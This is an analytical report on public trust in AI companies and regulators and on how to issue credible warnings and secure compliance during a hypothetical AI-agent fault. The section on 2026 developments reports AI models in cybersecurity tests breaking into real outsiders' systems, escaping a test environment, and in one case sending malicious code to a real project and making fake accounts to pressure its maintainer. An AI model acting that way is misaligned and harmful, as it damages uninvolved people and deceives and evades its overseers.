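The complaint against the government is also mostly that it has done too little. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent thought so, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. In September, 86 per cent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. An agency that ordered a shutdown would therefore be answering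 a public demand for action, at least until the shutdown began to cost people money. By the end of the pandemic, many of the people who trusted health agencies least were complaining that the agencies had done too much.

### Other countries, and whether trust carries over

Trust in AI companies varies widely between countries. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries by subtracting the share of people who distrust the brand from the share who trust it. Net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the previous year, it fell in the United States, Canada and Australia and rose in most of the other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of respondents in an international survey expect AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, up from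 55 per cent in 2024. People in different countries would therefore enter a global AI emergency with very different attitudes. In India, people might be too willing to accept a developer's assurance that its agents are safe.

In a comparison of Denmark and Romania, higher trust in institutions did not go with higher trust in AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of Danes tend to trust their parliament, compared with only 25 per cent of Romanians. Romanians' average trust in AI was 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 in Denmark. Romanians also rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate, at 4.2 against 3.7. Two countries are too few to settle whether the two kinds of trust are related, and the Romanian sample contained too many educated, urban and young people.

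Lucau and colleagues also cite a model of trust in AI that researchers at KPMG and the University of Melbourne based on individuals in many countries. The strongest predictor of trust was confidence in AI governance, meaning confidence in the organisations that develop AI and in the adequacy of the rules. Its standardised coefficient was 0.62, so a difference of one standard deviation in this confidence went with a difference of 0.62 standard deviations in trust. The coefficient for knowledge of AI and training in its use was only 0.11. The influence may run in both directions, since people who like AI may assume that it is well governed.

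*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to predict who would call AI good for humanity. By far the best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better. Trust in other people predicted a more favourable view of AI, but confidence in government sometimes predicted a less favourable one after adjusting for the other factors in the model.

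Flanders and Nungsari suggest that institutions could affect opinions of AI in two ways. Some people may welcome AI because they trust the authorities to control it. Others may welcome it because they consider officials corrupt or incompetent and would prefer a machine. The survey could not separate these groups, but they would behave differently if AI agents developed a fault. The second group would have little reason to obey a regulator, and might believe a chatbot instead. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew, and 13 per cent get news from them.

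### What the developers and regulators did in 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real computer systems that belonged to outsiders. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google had too. According to Reuters, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its investigation of a July test in which an Anthropic model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted.

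Anthropic answered in two reports. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) said that the models in its four cases had been told they were in a simulation, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic's October report on the British test called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". OpenAI, which paused some training in September, wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

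A company that discloses embarrassing failures like these may seem more honest but less competent. Being thought honest is more useful if the company later has to issue a warning, but none of these polls measured trust in honesty and trust in competence separately.

Anthropic's record on promises is harder to defend. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors kept going. There is a case for this, since a developer that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful rival. But the public would have to rely on this kind of promise in an emergency, and it will now be harder to believe.

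The decision was one of the reasons for a public statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model and said that no incident had prompted it.

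The signatories matter because journalists would ask independent experts to confirm or dispute a developer's warning, and some of those experts have already said they do not trust Anthropic. The signatories do not represent the public, most of whom have no opinion of the company.

Regulators have little track record of their own. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter Transformer. EconoTimes reports that Trump favours voluntary safeguards and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. The European Commission gained powers in August to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain their models, and in December Bloomberg reported that it was planning formal investigations.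 Some lawyers doubt that the law covers such tests, because it exempts research. The British institute ran its July test with the internet connected and the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. That test reached an uninvolved outsider, which will make it harder for the institute to tell developers how to contain their models, though it did publish what happened.

### Why people distrust the companies

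In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei calls distrust of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades, with AI as its latest target. Amodei denies that warnings about AI's risks are the main cause. Amodei thinks the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and says that curing cancer would do more for trust than any advertising.

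Critics put more of the blame on the companies. Futurism points to firms that attribute layoffs to AI and force it into every product. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former tech executive Steve Dowling says AI leaders talk of catastrophe partly to raise money and partly to justify their companies' existence. Axios adds that the executives may sincerely believe what they say. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) blames poor communication, and quotes a corporate reputation specialist who thinks the first company to master it will win. A conservative opinion column in The Blaze traces the right's suspicion to years of disputes over social media censorship, and says that alarming statements from AI's own leaders have added to public unease.

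The timing of the polls supports Amodei's account of how low trust is. The campaign group Public Citizen lists a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 82 per cent of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves. Pew found the same level of distrust of AI companies in February 2026, before the summer's disclosures, as in 2024. The federal government's low ratings also suggest that distrust extends beyond AI.

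But a general crisis of trust cannot explain why some companies have gained trust and others have lost it. In the year to April 2026, Morning Consult's net trust score rose by 6 points for Google's Gemini and fell by 5.5 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The average for ten leading AI brands rose to 12.1 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs attributed to AI, deepfakes, and chatbots linked to mental-health and privacy incidents. Gallup (2026) also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year, after two years of improvement. Romania also fits poorly with Amodei's view, since people there distrust their institutions but trust AI as much as Danes do.

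The idea that alarming messages caused the distrust has the weakest support. In a poll described by TechSpot, the heads of Google and Anthropic had similar ratings among young people, 26 and 24 per cent, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much better known for warnings. In Morning Consult's polling, a third of Americans accused the companies of playing down the risks. The list of statements offered did not include one about exaggerating the risks, so the poll cannot show which complaint is more common.

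Distrust of big companies and government probably explains most of the low level of trust, and AI companies' conduct explains more of the recent changes. None of these pollsters asked the same question about trust in AI companies just before and just after the disclosures and the dropped commitments, so it is unclear how much those events added to the distrust.

Amodei's remedy would also solve only part of the problem, because a cure for cancer would show that AI companies are competent but not that they are honest. Someone could be grateful for the cure and still not believe the company when it said a faulty agent was safe to switch back on.

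### Measuring what an emergency would need

A more useful survey would describe a specific request and ask people what they would do. For the agent fault, the question could be: "You use an AI agent to order stock for your shop. [Messenger] says the agent has a serious fault and asks everyone to switch it off for three days. What would you do?" The messenger would be the agent's developer, a government regulator, an independent scientist or the person's employer. None of the polls described above asked this.

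Each person should hear from only one of the four messengers, chosen at random. People who hear from all four will compare them and may give the answers they think are expected. With random assignment, any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the messenger. About 390 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points four times out of five, so the survey would need roughly 1,600 people. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many.

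A few follow-up questions would separate the attitudes that existing polls mix together.

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Do you think the fault is real? | Credibility |
| Would you switch off at once, wait for someone else to confirm it, or carry on? | Compliance, and how much delay to expect |
| Whose confirmation would you wait for? | Which second messenger to prepare |
| Would you switch back on when the same messenger said it was safe? | Belief in reassurance |
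| Do you think other users would switch off? | Expectations that affect coordination |

Survey answers will be too optimistic, because people overstate their obedience and lose nothing by switching off an imaginary agent. In the earlier example, the fault died out only if more than 67 per cent of agents were off, so if 70 per cent of respondents said they would switch theirs off, the share who actually did could well be too low. A regulator could check the answers by asking a random sample of users to do something small, such as pausing an agent for ten minutes during an announced drill, and counting how many do.

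A separate survey should cover the people who run AI agents for businesses, since one technician may control thousands of agents. Employers may be effective messengers. They scored better than AI companies and the federal government in Morning Consult's ratings, at least for using AI responsibly, though the ratings did not cover independent scientists. Pew Research Center also found that 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

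Pollsters should also repeat the survey with the same people every few months and report the results by party, because trust in a regulator could shift as quickly and as unevenly as trust in the CDC did.

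## Giving a warning that people will believe

A source that has raised false alarms can still get people to act, though probably fewer of them. Most studies of weather warnings find that false alarms reduce the response modestly or not at all, and people tend to respond better when a warning states how likely the danger is. Some people also suspect that AI developers announce dangers to advertise their products. Anthropic met this suspicion in April 2026, when it said that one of its models was too good at hacking for general release. Independent tests have since supported most of what it said about the model's abilities.

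### What false alarms do

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so these warnings are a good test of the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding after hearing too many false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where a larger share of past warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings, so they could only infer that people in those areas were slower to take cover.

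For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone in 17 places within a month of severe weather. Their results imply that when a county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower. These effects are large, but only 11 per cent of the people they tried to reach took part, and the 17 places could easily differ in other ways that affect how people respond. The researchers also urge caution about the results.

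People also had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. About 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. False alarms that people barely notice seem unlikely to change their behaviour so much.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took protective action. But on average, nearly nine in ten warnings in these counties had been false. Few participants therefore lived in a county with a good record, and the survey could have missed a difference between counties with good and bad records.

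Beliefs about false alarms have inconsistent effects too. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act on a warning. But *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Japan, found that people who thought this were less likely to evacuate. The link was weaker among those who reacted to a false alarm with positive feelings, such as feeling at ease.

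Experiments avoid the problem of comparing places that differ in many ways. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave 2,000 people in Britain a new forecast in each of ten rounds and asked how much of a 500-point budget they would spend on protection from extreme weather. One group received false alarms in 48 per cent of the first nine rounds, compared with 13 per cent for a group with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the last round, the first group spent 305 points on average, only 8 per cent less than the second group's 330. But early false alarms reduced spending about as much as recent ones, so the effect did not fade, at least within the ten-minute experiment.

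LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students manage a town's roads in winter. Each night they chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and some students' computers gave more false alarms because they recommended salt at a lower risk of frost. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports the results for 354 students. As the share of false alarms fell from 68 to 53 per cent, average trust in the forecasts rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale. Students followed the computer most closely when its share of false alarms was in the middle of this range. The computer with the fewest false alarms also missed the most frosts, which may be why students followed it less closely than the one in the middle.

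Stating the probability of frost worked better than reducing false alarms. Cutting false alarms from 64 to 60 per cent made no measurable difference, but students who saw the probability beside the advice followed it more closely and made better decisions.

A single false alarm may do little harm. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people conducted shortly afterwards, which found that most were still willing to follow such alerts. Repeated false alarms seem to be worse. The emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, has often sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore", and would now wait to find out whether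 an alarm was real.

An agency can also damage its reputation by staying silent to protect it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares a false alarm about a volcano with failures to warn. Later reviewers considered the evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77 justified, although the feared eruption never came. Authorities who gave no adequate warning before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 faced lasting criticism.

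### The arithmetic of a warning

Warnings can deserve attention even if most of them are false. Suppose that a developer investigates 1,000 possible faults in AI agents, of which 50 are dangerous. It warns the public about 90 per cent of the dangerous faults and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Given a warning, the chance that the fault is dangerous rises from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent.

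A more alarmist developer that warns in 40 per cent of harmless cases would give the same 45 correct warnings but 380 false ones. When it gave a warning, the chance of danger would be only 11 per cent.

Multiplying odds gives the same results and makes it easier to add a second source. Before any warning, the odds of danger are 1 to 19. A warning from the careful developer multiplies them by 9, because it is nine times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not (90 ÷ 10). A warning from the alarmist developer multiplies them by 2.25 (90 ÷ 40). If the alarmist developer warns, and a source as accurate as the careful developer investigates separately and also warns, the odds become 20.25 to 19 (1 × 2.25 × 9 = 20.25).

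Whether an 11 or 32 per cent chance of danger is enough to act on depends on what the listener could lose. Suppose a shopkeeper would lose $1,000 by switching off an ordering agent for three days, and $5,000 by leaving it on if the fault proved dangerous. Switching it off is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 20 per cent (1,000 ÷ 5,000).

| Who has warned | Odds of danger | Chance of danger | Does the shopkeeper switch off? |
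|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 19 | 5% | No |
| Alarmist developer | 2.25 to 19 | 11% | No |
| Careful developer | 9 to 19 | 32% | Yes |
| Alarmist developer, then a careful independent source | 20.25 to 19 | 52% | Yes |

The shopkeeper acts on the careful developer's warnings even though two thirds of them are false. The shopkeeper would stop doing so if the developer warned in more than about 19 per cent of harmless cases. But the shopkeeper has to guess how often each source is wrong. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes the careful developer is alarmist will ignore its warnings, so undeserved distrust has the same effect on the response as a bad record.

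A second source helps only if it checks the danger independently. If a regulator repeats whatever the alarmist developer reports, hearing from both leaves the chance of danger at 11 per cent.

A warning is also less credible when the danger is rare. If only 1 per cent of possible faults were dangerous, even the careful developer's warning would mean just an 8 per cent chance that the fault was dangerous. A warning from a second careful source would raise that to 45 per cent. Most people would probably consider an AI emergency rare, since they have never experienced one. A first warning from a single company is therefore unlikely to convince them, whatever the company's record.

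### The Mythos announcement

In March 2026 leaked drafts of a blog post revealed that Anthropic was developing a model called Mythos, according to a timeline on mythos.one. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) publicly reported that an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

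Criminals could use the same ability to break into computers, and Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It therefore had no plans to release the model generally, but gave access to large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first.

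Outsiders could check only part of this at the time. Anthropic described some flaws that programmers had already repaired. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the documents describing the flaws. Once the flaws are fixed and Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can recompute the codes and confirm that the company wrote the descriptions before it published the codes.

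In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Several of the people involved, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. OpenAI's caution may have been reasonable given what it knew, but it allowed sceptics to cite GPT-2 as a false alarm when AI companies gave later warnings.

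Some commentators dismissed the Mythos announcement as marketing. The YouTube channel Internet of Bugs called it a stunt and linked it to AI companies' need for investment. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said on a podcast that there was no evidence so far that Mythos was a significantly larger leap than earlier models had been. A security company reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the same analysis. But the company had shown those models the specific code that contained each flaw, and much of the difficulty lies in finding that code within a huge program.

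The doubts about Anthropic's motives had a better basis. Companies rarely give up revenue on purpose. Anthropic also could have repaired the software quietly and let government testers announce the results, but instead it put up a polished website with a list of famous partners.

Others thought Anthropic had acted sensibly. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, considered the security risks credible and the restriction "a reasonable trade-off". Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a consequential breakthrough. Anthropic was also warning about its own product, unlike Thomas Edison, who publicised the dangers of alternating current in the 1880s while selling a competing system.

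Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Britain could provide it because its AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and had tested earlier models in the same way. The institute published its results within about a week, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

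No one was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought the institute's report supported Anthropic's claims, while the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that the jury was "still out". But Quinn based these doubts on the institute's own findings, which suggests that at least some sceptics accepted the institute as a fair judge.

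Later tests strengthened Anthropic's case. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second simulation, which the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would soon spread, and within weeks a competitor had come close.

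On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It still restricts the most advanced hacking abilities, and since October security professionals have applied for one of three levels of access.

Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities now look sound. The summer's break-ins during cybersecurity tests also showed that the danger extended beyond simulations. The warning of severe harm is harder to judge, because the early repairs were meant to prevent that harm. The tests do not show whether Anthropic also wanted publicity, but it could have wanted publicity and still been right about the danger. People deciding whether to update their software needed to know only about the danger.

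### The charge of crying wolf

AI safety campaigners face a broader version of the complaint about Anthropic. At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the campaigners' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

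Safety advocates answer that their critics rarely name a prediction that failed. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people could arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. Advocates also argue that they can ask for rules without predicting catastrophe, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify a precaution. The historical comparison with railways is also weak, because many AI researchers take the possibility of human extinction seriously. Some Victorian doctors feared that train travel caused madness, but experts did not expect railways to end the world.

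There is some truth to the charge, however. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations, because it said they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Publicly available models had already passed that level without a catastrophe. When a threshold is set too low, people can more easily dismiss later ones that are better supported.

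Few of the warnings from advocates have proved false, partly because few included a date or a measurable outcome that could be checked. Without such warnings, listeners have no record from which to judge how careful the source is. Precautions can also hide the evidence that a warning was right. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

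The polls show no sign that general warnings have made Americans complacent, but people may mistake a specific warning about a fault in their AI agents for another general statement about the dangers of AI.

### Candour about doubts and drawbacks

An honest warning often includes facts that weaken its appeal. In experiments published in 2021, the Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues tested the effect of such facts on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read a text about a COVID-19 vaccine that was vague and reassuring, openly described the vaccine's good features, or openly described its bad ones. People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to accept the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more.

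Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it led to less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. The authorities therefore could not have persuaded people by keeping quiet about the drawbacks, though being open about them would have meant fewer vaccinations in the short term.

If compliance were only just high enough to stop the agent fault from spreading, a frank account of the repair's drawbacks could put off a few users and let the outbreak grow. The trust gained by being frank would help only later, such as with a second shutdown or the announcement that the agents were safe again. The experiments asked about a product that people might not want to take. People who are already frightened of the fault may react differently to being told the drawbacks of a shutdown.

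Candour about uncertainty has a clearer benefit. Batteux and colleagues found that it protects trust when the evidence changes, so it might have reduced the loss of trust when officials reversed their advice on masks. But a low probability can backfire when given on its own. In another of LeClerc's experiments, the chance of frost was sometimes around 20 per cent, high enough to make salting worthwhile. Students who saw that number salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Many people probably take "20 per cent" to mean "unlikely" and don't consider whether a precaution is still worthwhile.

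A warning should give the probability of danger, the recommended action and the reason for it. For the agent fault, a regulator could say there is about a one-in-three chance that the fault is dangerous, and that users should switch off their agents because three days without one would do most of them much less harm than the fault would. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, much as fire-danger ratings do. People are then less likely to treat a quiet week as proof that the forecasters were wrong.

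The wording also affects how people judge a false alarm later. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, and some of them spoke of lies. An agency can encourage the first view by publishing what it knew when it decided to warn. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that such transparency can reduce scepticism. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) recommends that experts and officials talk to communities both before and after an event. The US weather service has no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why.

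### Costly signals

A source can also support a warning with a costly signal, an act that requires a sacrifice people would not make unless they believed the warning. How strongly the act is evidence of belief depends on how much more likely believers are to do it than other people, just as the strength of a warning depends on how much more likely it is to be given when the danger is real than when it isn't.

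Some resignations pass this test. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking shares that made up most of the family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but Kokotajlo did not know that at the time. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned the next month and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so resigning was a smaller sacrifice. Both cases are good evidence that the person was sincere but weaker evidence that the person was right, and neither came with enough detail for outsiders to check.

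Companies can show that they take a danger seriously by giving up time or sales. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That is a significant delay in a close race. But a company that cared only about protecting its secrets or avoiding an investigation would also have paused to fix the leak, so the pause is weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes other dangers. The rules that followed are probably more persuasive, since White and Eiser found that a lasting policy earns more trust than a single good act. OpenAI now keeps its most advanced training off the live internet and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

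Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks was harder to explain as a repair, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Sceptics can still point out that the announcement came 12 days after the public statement that called the company unsafe, and that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

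That estimate measures how much the delay helps the world, but the delay's value as a signal depends on how much Anthropic loses by it, which the company has not said. If it can use the idle computers for other research and catch up by spring, it loses little. The delay is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings, and would be stronger evidence if the company extended it while competitors pulled ahead. Holding back Mythos Preview was similar, since Anthropic lost two months of general sales but gained valuable publicity.

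The most useful costly signal in the agent fault would be for the developer to switch off all its agents, including the ones it uses itself, before asking anyone else to do the same. Users could see for themselves that it had done so, and a company that doubted the danger would be reluctant to turn away its customers.

### The order of a warning

Whether a developer should wait for confirmation before giving a warning depends on its reputation. In the arithmetic above, people who believe a developer is careful will act on its word alone, so that developer should warn them at once and let others confirm the problem later. If every agent is running and each faulty one affects three more, waiting for one round of spread triples the number of new faults. A developer with a reputation for hype gains less from speed, because many users won't act until someone else confirms the warning. It should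 contact independent testers in the first hour and, if possible, let them or the regulator make the announcement.

The table sets out an order for the agent fault. This order is a judgment based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | In the agent fault | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share the evidence | The developer gives the regulator and an outside tester its raw records as well as a summary | The tester can only repeat the developer's account |
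| 2. Bear the cost first | The developer switches off its own agents | Customers find some of them still running |
| 3. Warn | The regulator states the chance of danger, the action it recommends and the reason | Commentators discuss the developer's motives more than the fault |
| 4. Add independent voices | The tester and large employers publish their own assessments through channels people already use | Most users are still waiting for confirmation after several hours |
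| 5. Update at fixed times | The regulator reports every six hours, even when it has no news, and explains any change | Forged notices or rumours spread between updates |
| 6. Close the warning | The regulator says whether the danger was real and publishes what it knew when it gave the warning | Fewer users respond to the next drill |

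## Securing compliance and coordination when trust is low

A distrusted authority can still get much of what it needs in an emergency if it makes compliance easy and lets others make the request. Coordination is harder because rival AI developers and rival governments have strong reasons to doubt one another. Two of the companies that disclosed failures in 2026 may also soon face formal investigations.

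### Planning for mistrust

Bollyky and Petersen argue that governments should try to build trust but also prepare to manage without it, because building trust takes years and may fail. They recommend treating mistrust as a risk factor in its own right, which means measuring trust in each community, relying less on coercion, making compliance easier, and working through people each community already trusts.

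One proposal is for a dedicated unit, run by or with university researchers, to measure trust and publish its data. Surveys alone would overstate trust, because people who distrust the government are more likely to refuse to answer. Social media posts mostly reflect the views of the most vocal people and may miss the quiet majority, so the unit would also need observers in particular communities. Denmark's HOPE project combined all three methods during the pandemic. For AI agents, differences between industries may matter more than differences between towns. For example, hospitals might follow a regulator's instructions while haulage firms ignore them, and a national poll would not show this.

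The evidence against coercion is weaker than the advice suggests. Bollyky and Petersen cite a study of 41 communities with little trust in government, which found no link between strict rules and more hand-washing or physical distancing. But governments can't police hand-washing, and they may have imposed the strictest rules where outbreaks looked worst, which could hide a real benefit. Bollyky and Petersen also cite a paper by Schmelz, who warns that enforcement may reduce voluntary support, especially where trust in government is weak. Mandates can work better in harmonious societies, where they reassure hesitant people that everyone else will comply, but in divided societies they may add little compliance and create some risk of conflict.

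Making compliance more affordable seems more likely to work. In American states with paid family and sick leave, people who could not otherwise have afforded to follow the rules appear to have complied more, although those states may also have differed in other ways.

In the best-known case of working through trusted messengers, Liberia's government and aid groups recruited youth leaders, pastors and imams to check households for infected people during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Transmission began to fall afterwards, but new treatment centres and safer burials arrived in the same period, so the recruits probably deserve only part of the credit. In Sierra Leone, community liaisons helped researchers win acceptance for trials of an Ebola vaccine. Churches and barber shops encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in majority Black communities in the United States, where people had historical reasons to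 distrust health campaigns.

For a fault in AI agents, the equivalent messengers might be trade associations or the local firms that maintain small companies' computers. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* includes supporting public trust among the jobs that businesses and civil society groups could do. A regulator would have to recruit these messengers before an emergency, because a trade association that first learns of the fault from the news can't vouch for official advice about it.

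### Who has to act, and what would move them

In the invented agent fault, the regulator needs six kinds of actor to do something, and trust matters more for some than for others.

People with an AI agent on a phone or home computer lose little by pausing it, and no inspector can check whether they have. Their compliance would depend mostly on trust, and partly on convenience. Bollyky and Petersen report that people comply more when they know what to do, understand why it helps and can do it without much burden. A pause button that keeps the user's settings and shows the planned restart date would make a request to pause easier to accept.

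For businesses that depend on agents, payments could be more effective than persuasion. In the earlier example, switching off cost the shopkeeper $1,000 and was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 20 per cent. If the government or the developer covered half of that cost, a chance above 10 per cent would be enough. The shopkeeper would then act even on the alarmist developer's warning, which implied an 11 per cent chance. Covering half the cost for 100,000 such shops would take $50 million. Some owners would take the money and leave their agents on, so payment should depend on the agents' activity records.

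Governments can also start with the organisations they control. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The regulators had authority over these organisations, so they did not first have to win over the public.

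Cloud providers rent out the computers that many agents run on. This gives them direct technical control over those agents, but they would be using it against paying customers. A legal order would oblige them to act and could protect them if customers sued. If they doubted that the regulator had identified the right customers, though, they might still delay while their lawyers argued.

Rival developers have the same power over their own agents, and their main worry is losing customers to competitors that stay online. Bollyky and Petersen note that people get angry and contribute less when they see others freeloading, and companies would probably react similarly. But a suspension is easy to observe, since anyone with an account can test whether a competitor's agents still respond, although not whether the competitor still uses them internally. An order covering every developer at once would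 remove much of the need for trust between them. It would also protect them from being suspected of running a cartel because they stopped selling together.

The national regulator needs to trust the developer more than any other actor does, because at first it would have little evidence of its own. Independent testing can reduce that dependence but takes time.

Foreign governments are the hardest to persuade. No regulator can give them orders, and they may suspect that a request to switch off agents is an attempt to hold back their companies. They would act mainly out of self-interest, once they had seen evidence their own experts could check.

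### Whether a few companies could act alone

Public trust may matter less if a few companies can switch off most agents. In the earlier model, the fault dies out once more than two thirds of agents are off, so developers need less cooperation from everyone else if they switch off more agents themselves.

| Share of all agents that developers switch off | Compliance needed among users who control the rest |
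|---|---|
| 0% | More than 67% |
| 30% | More than 52% |
| 50% | More than 33% |
| 60% | More than 17% |
| 70% | None |

When developers control the servers that run half of all agents, even a thoroughly distrusted regulator could probably get the one-third compliance it needs from the remaining users.

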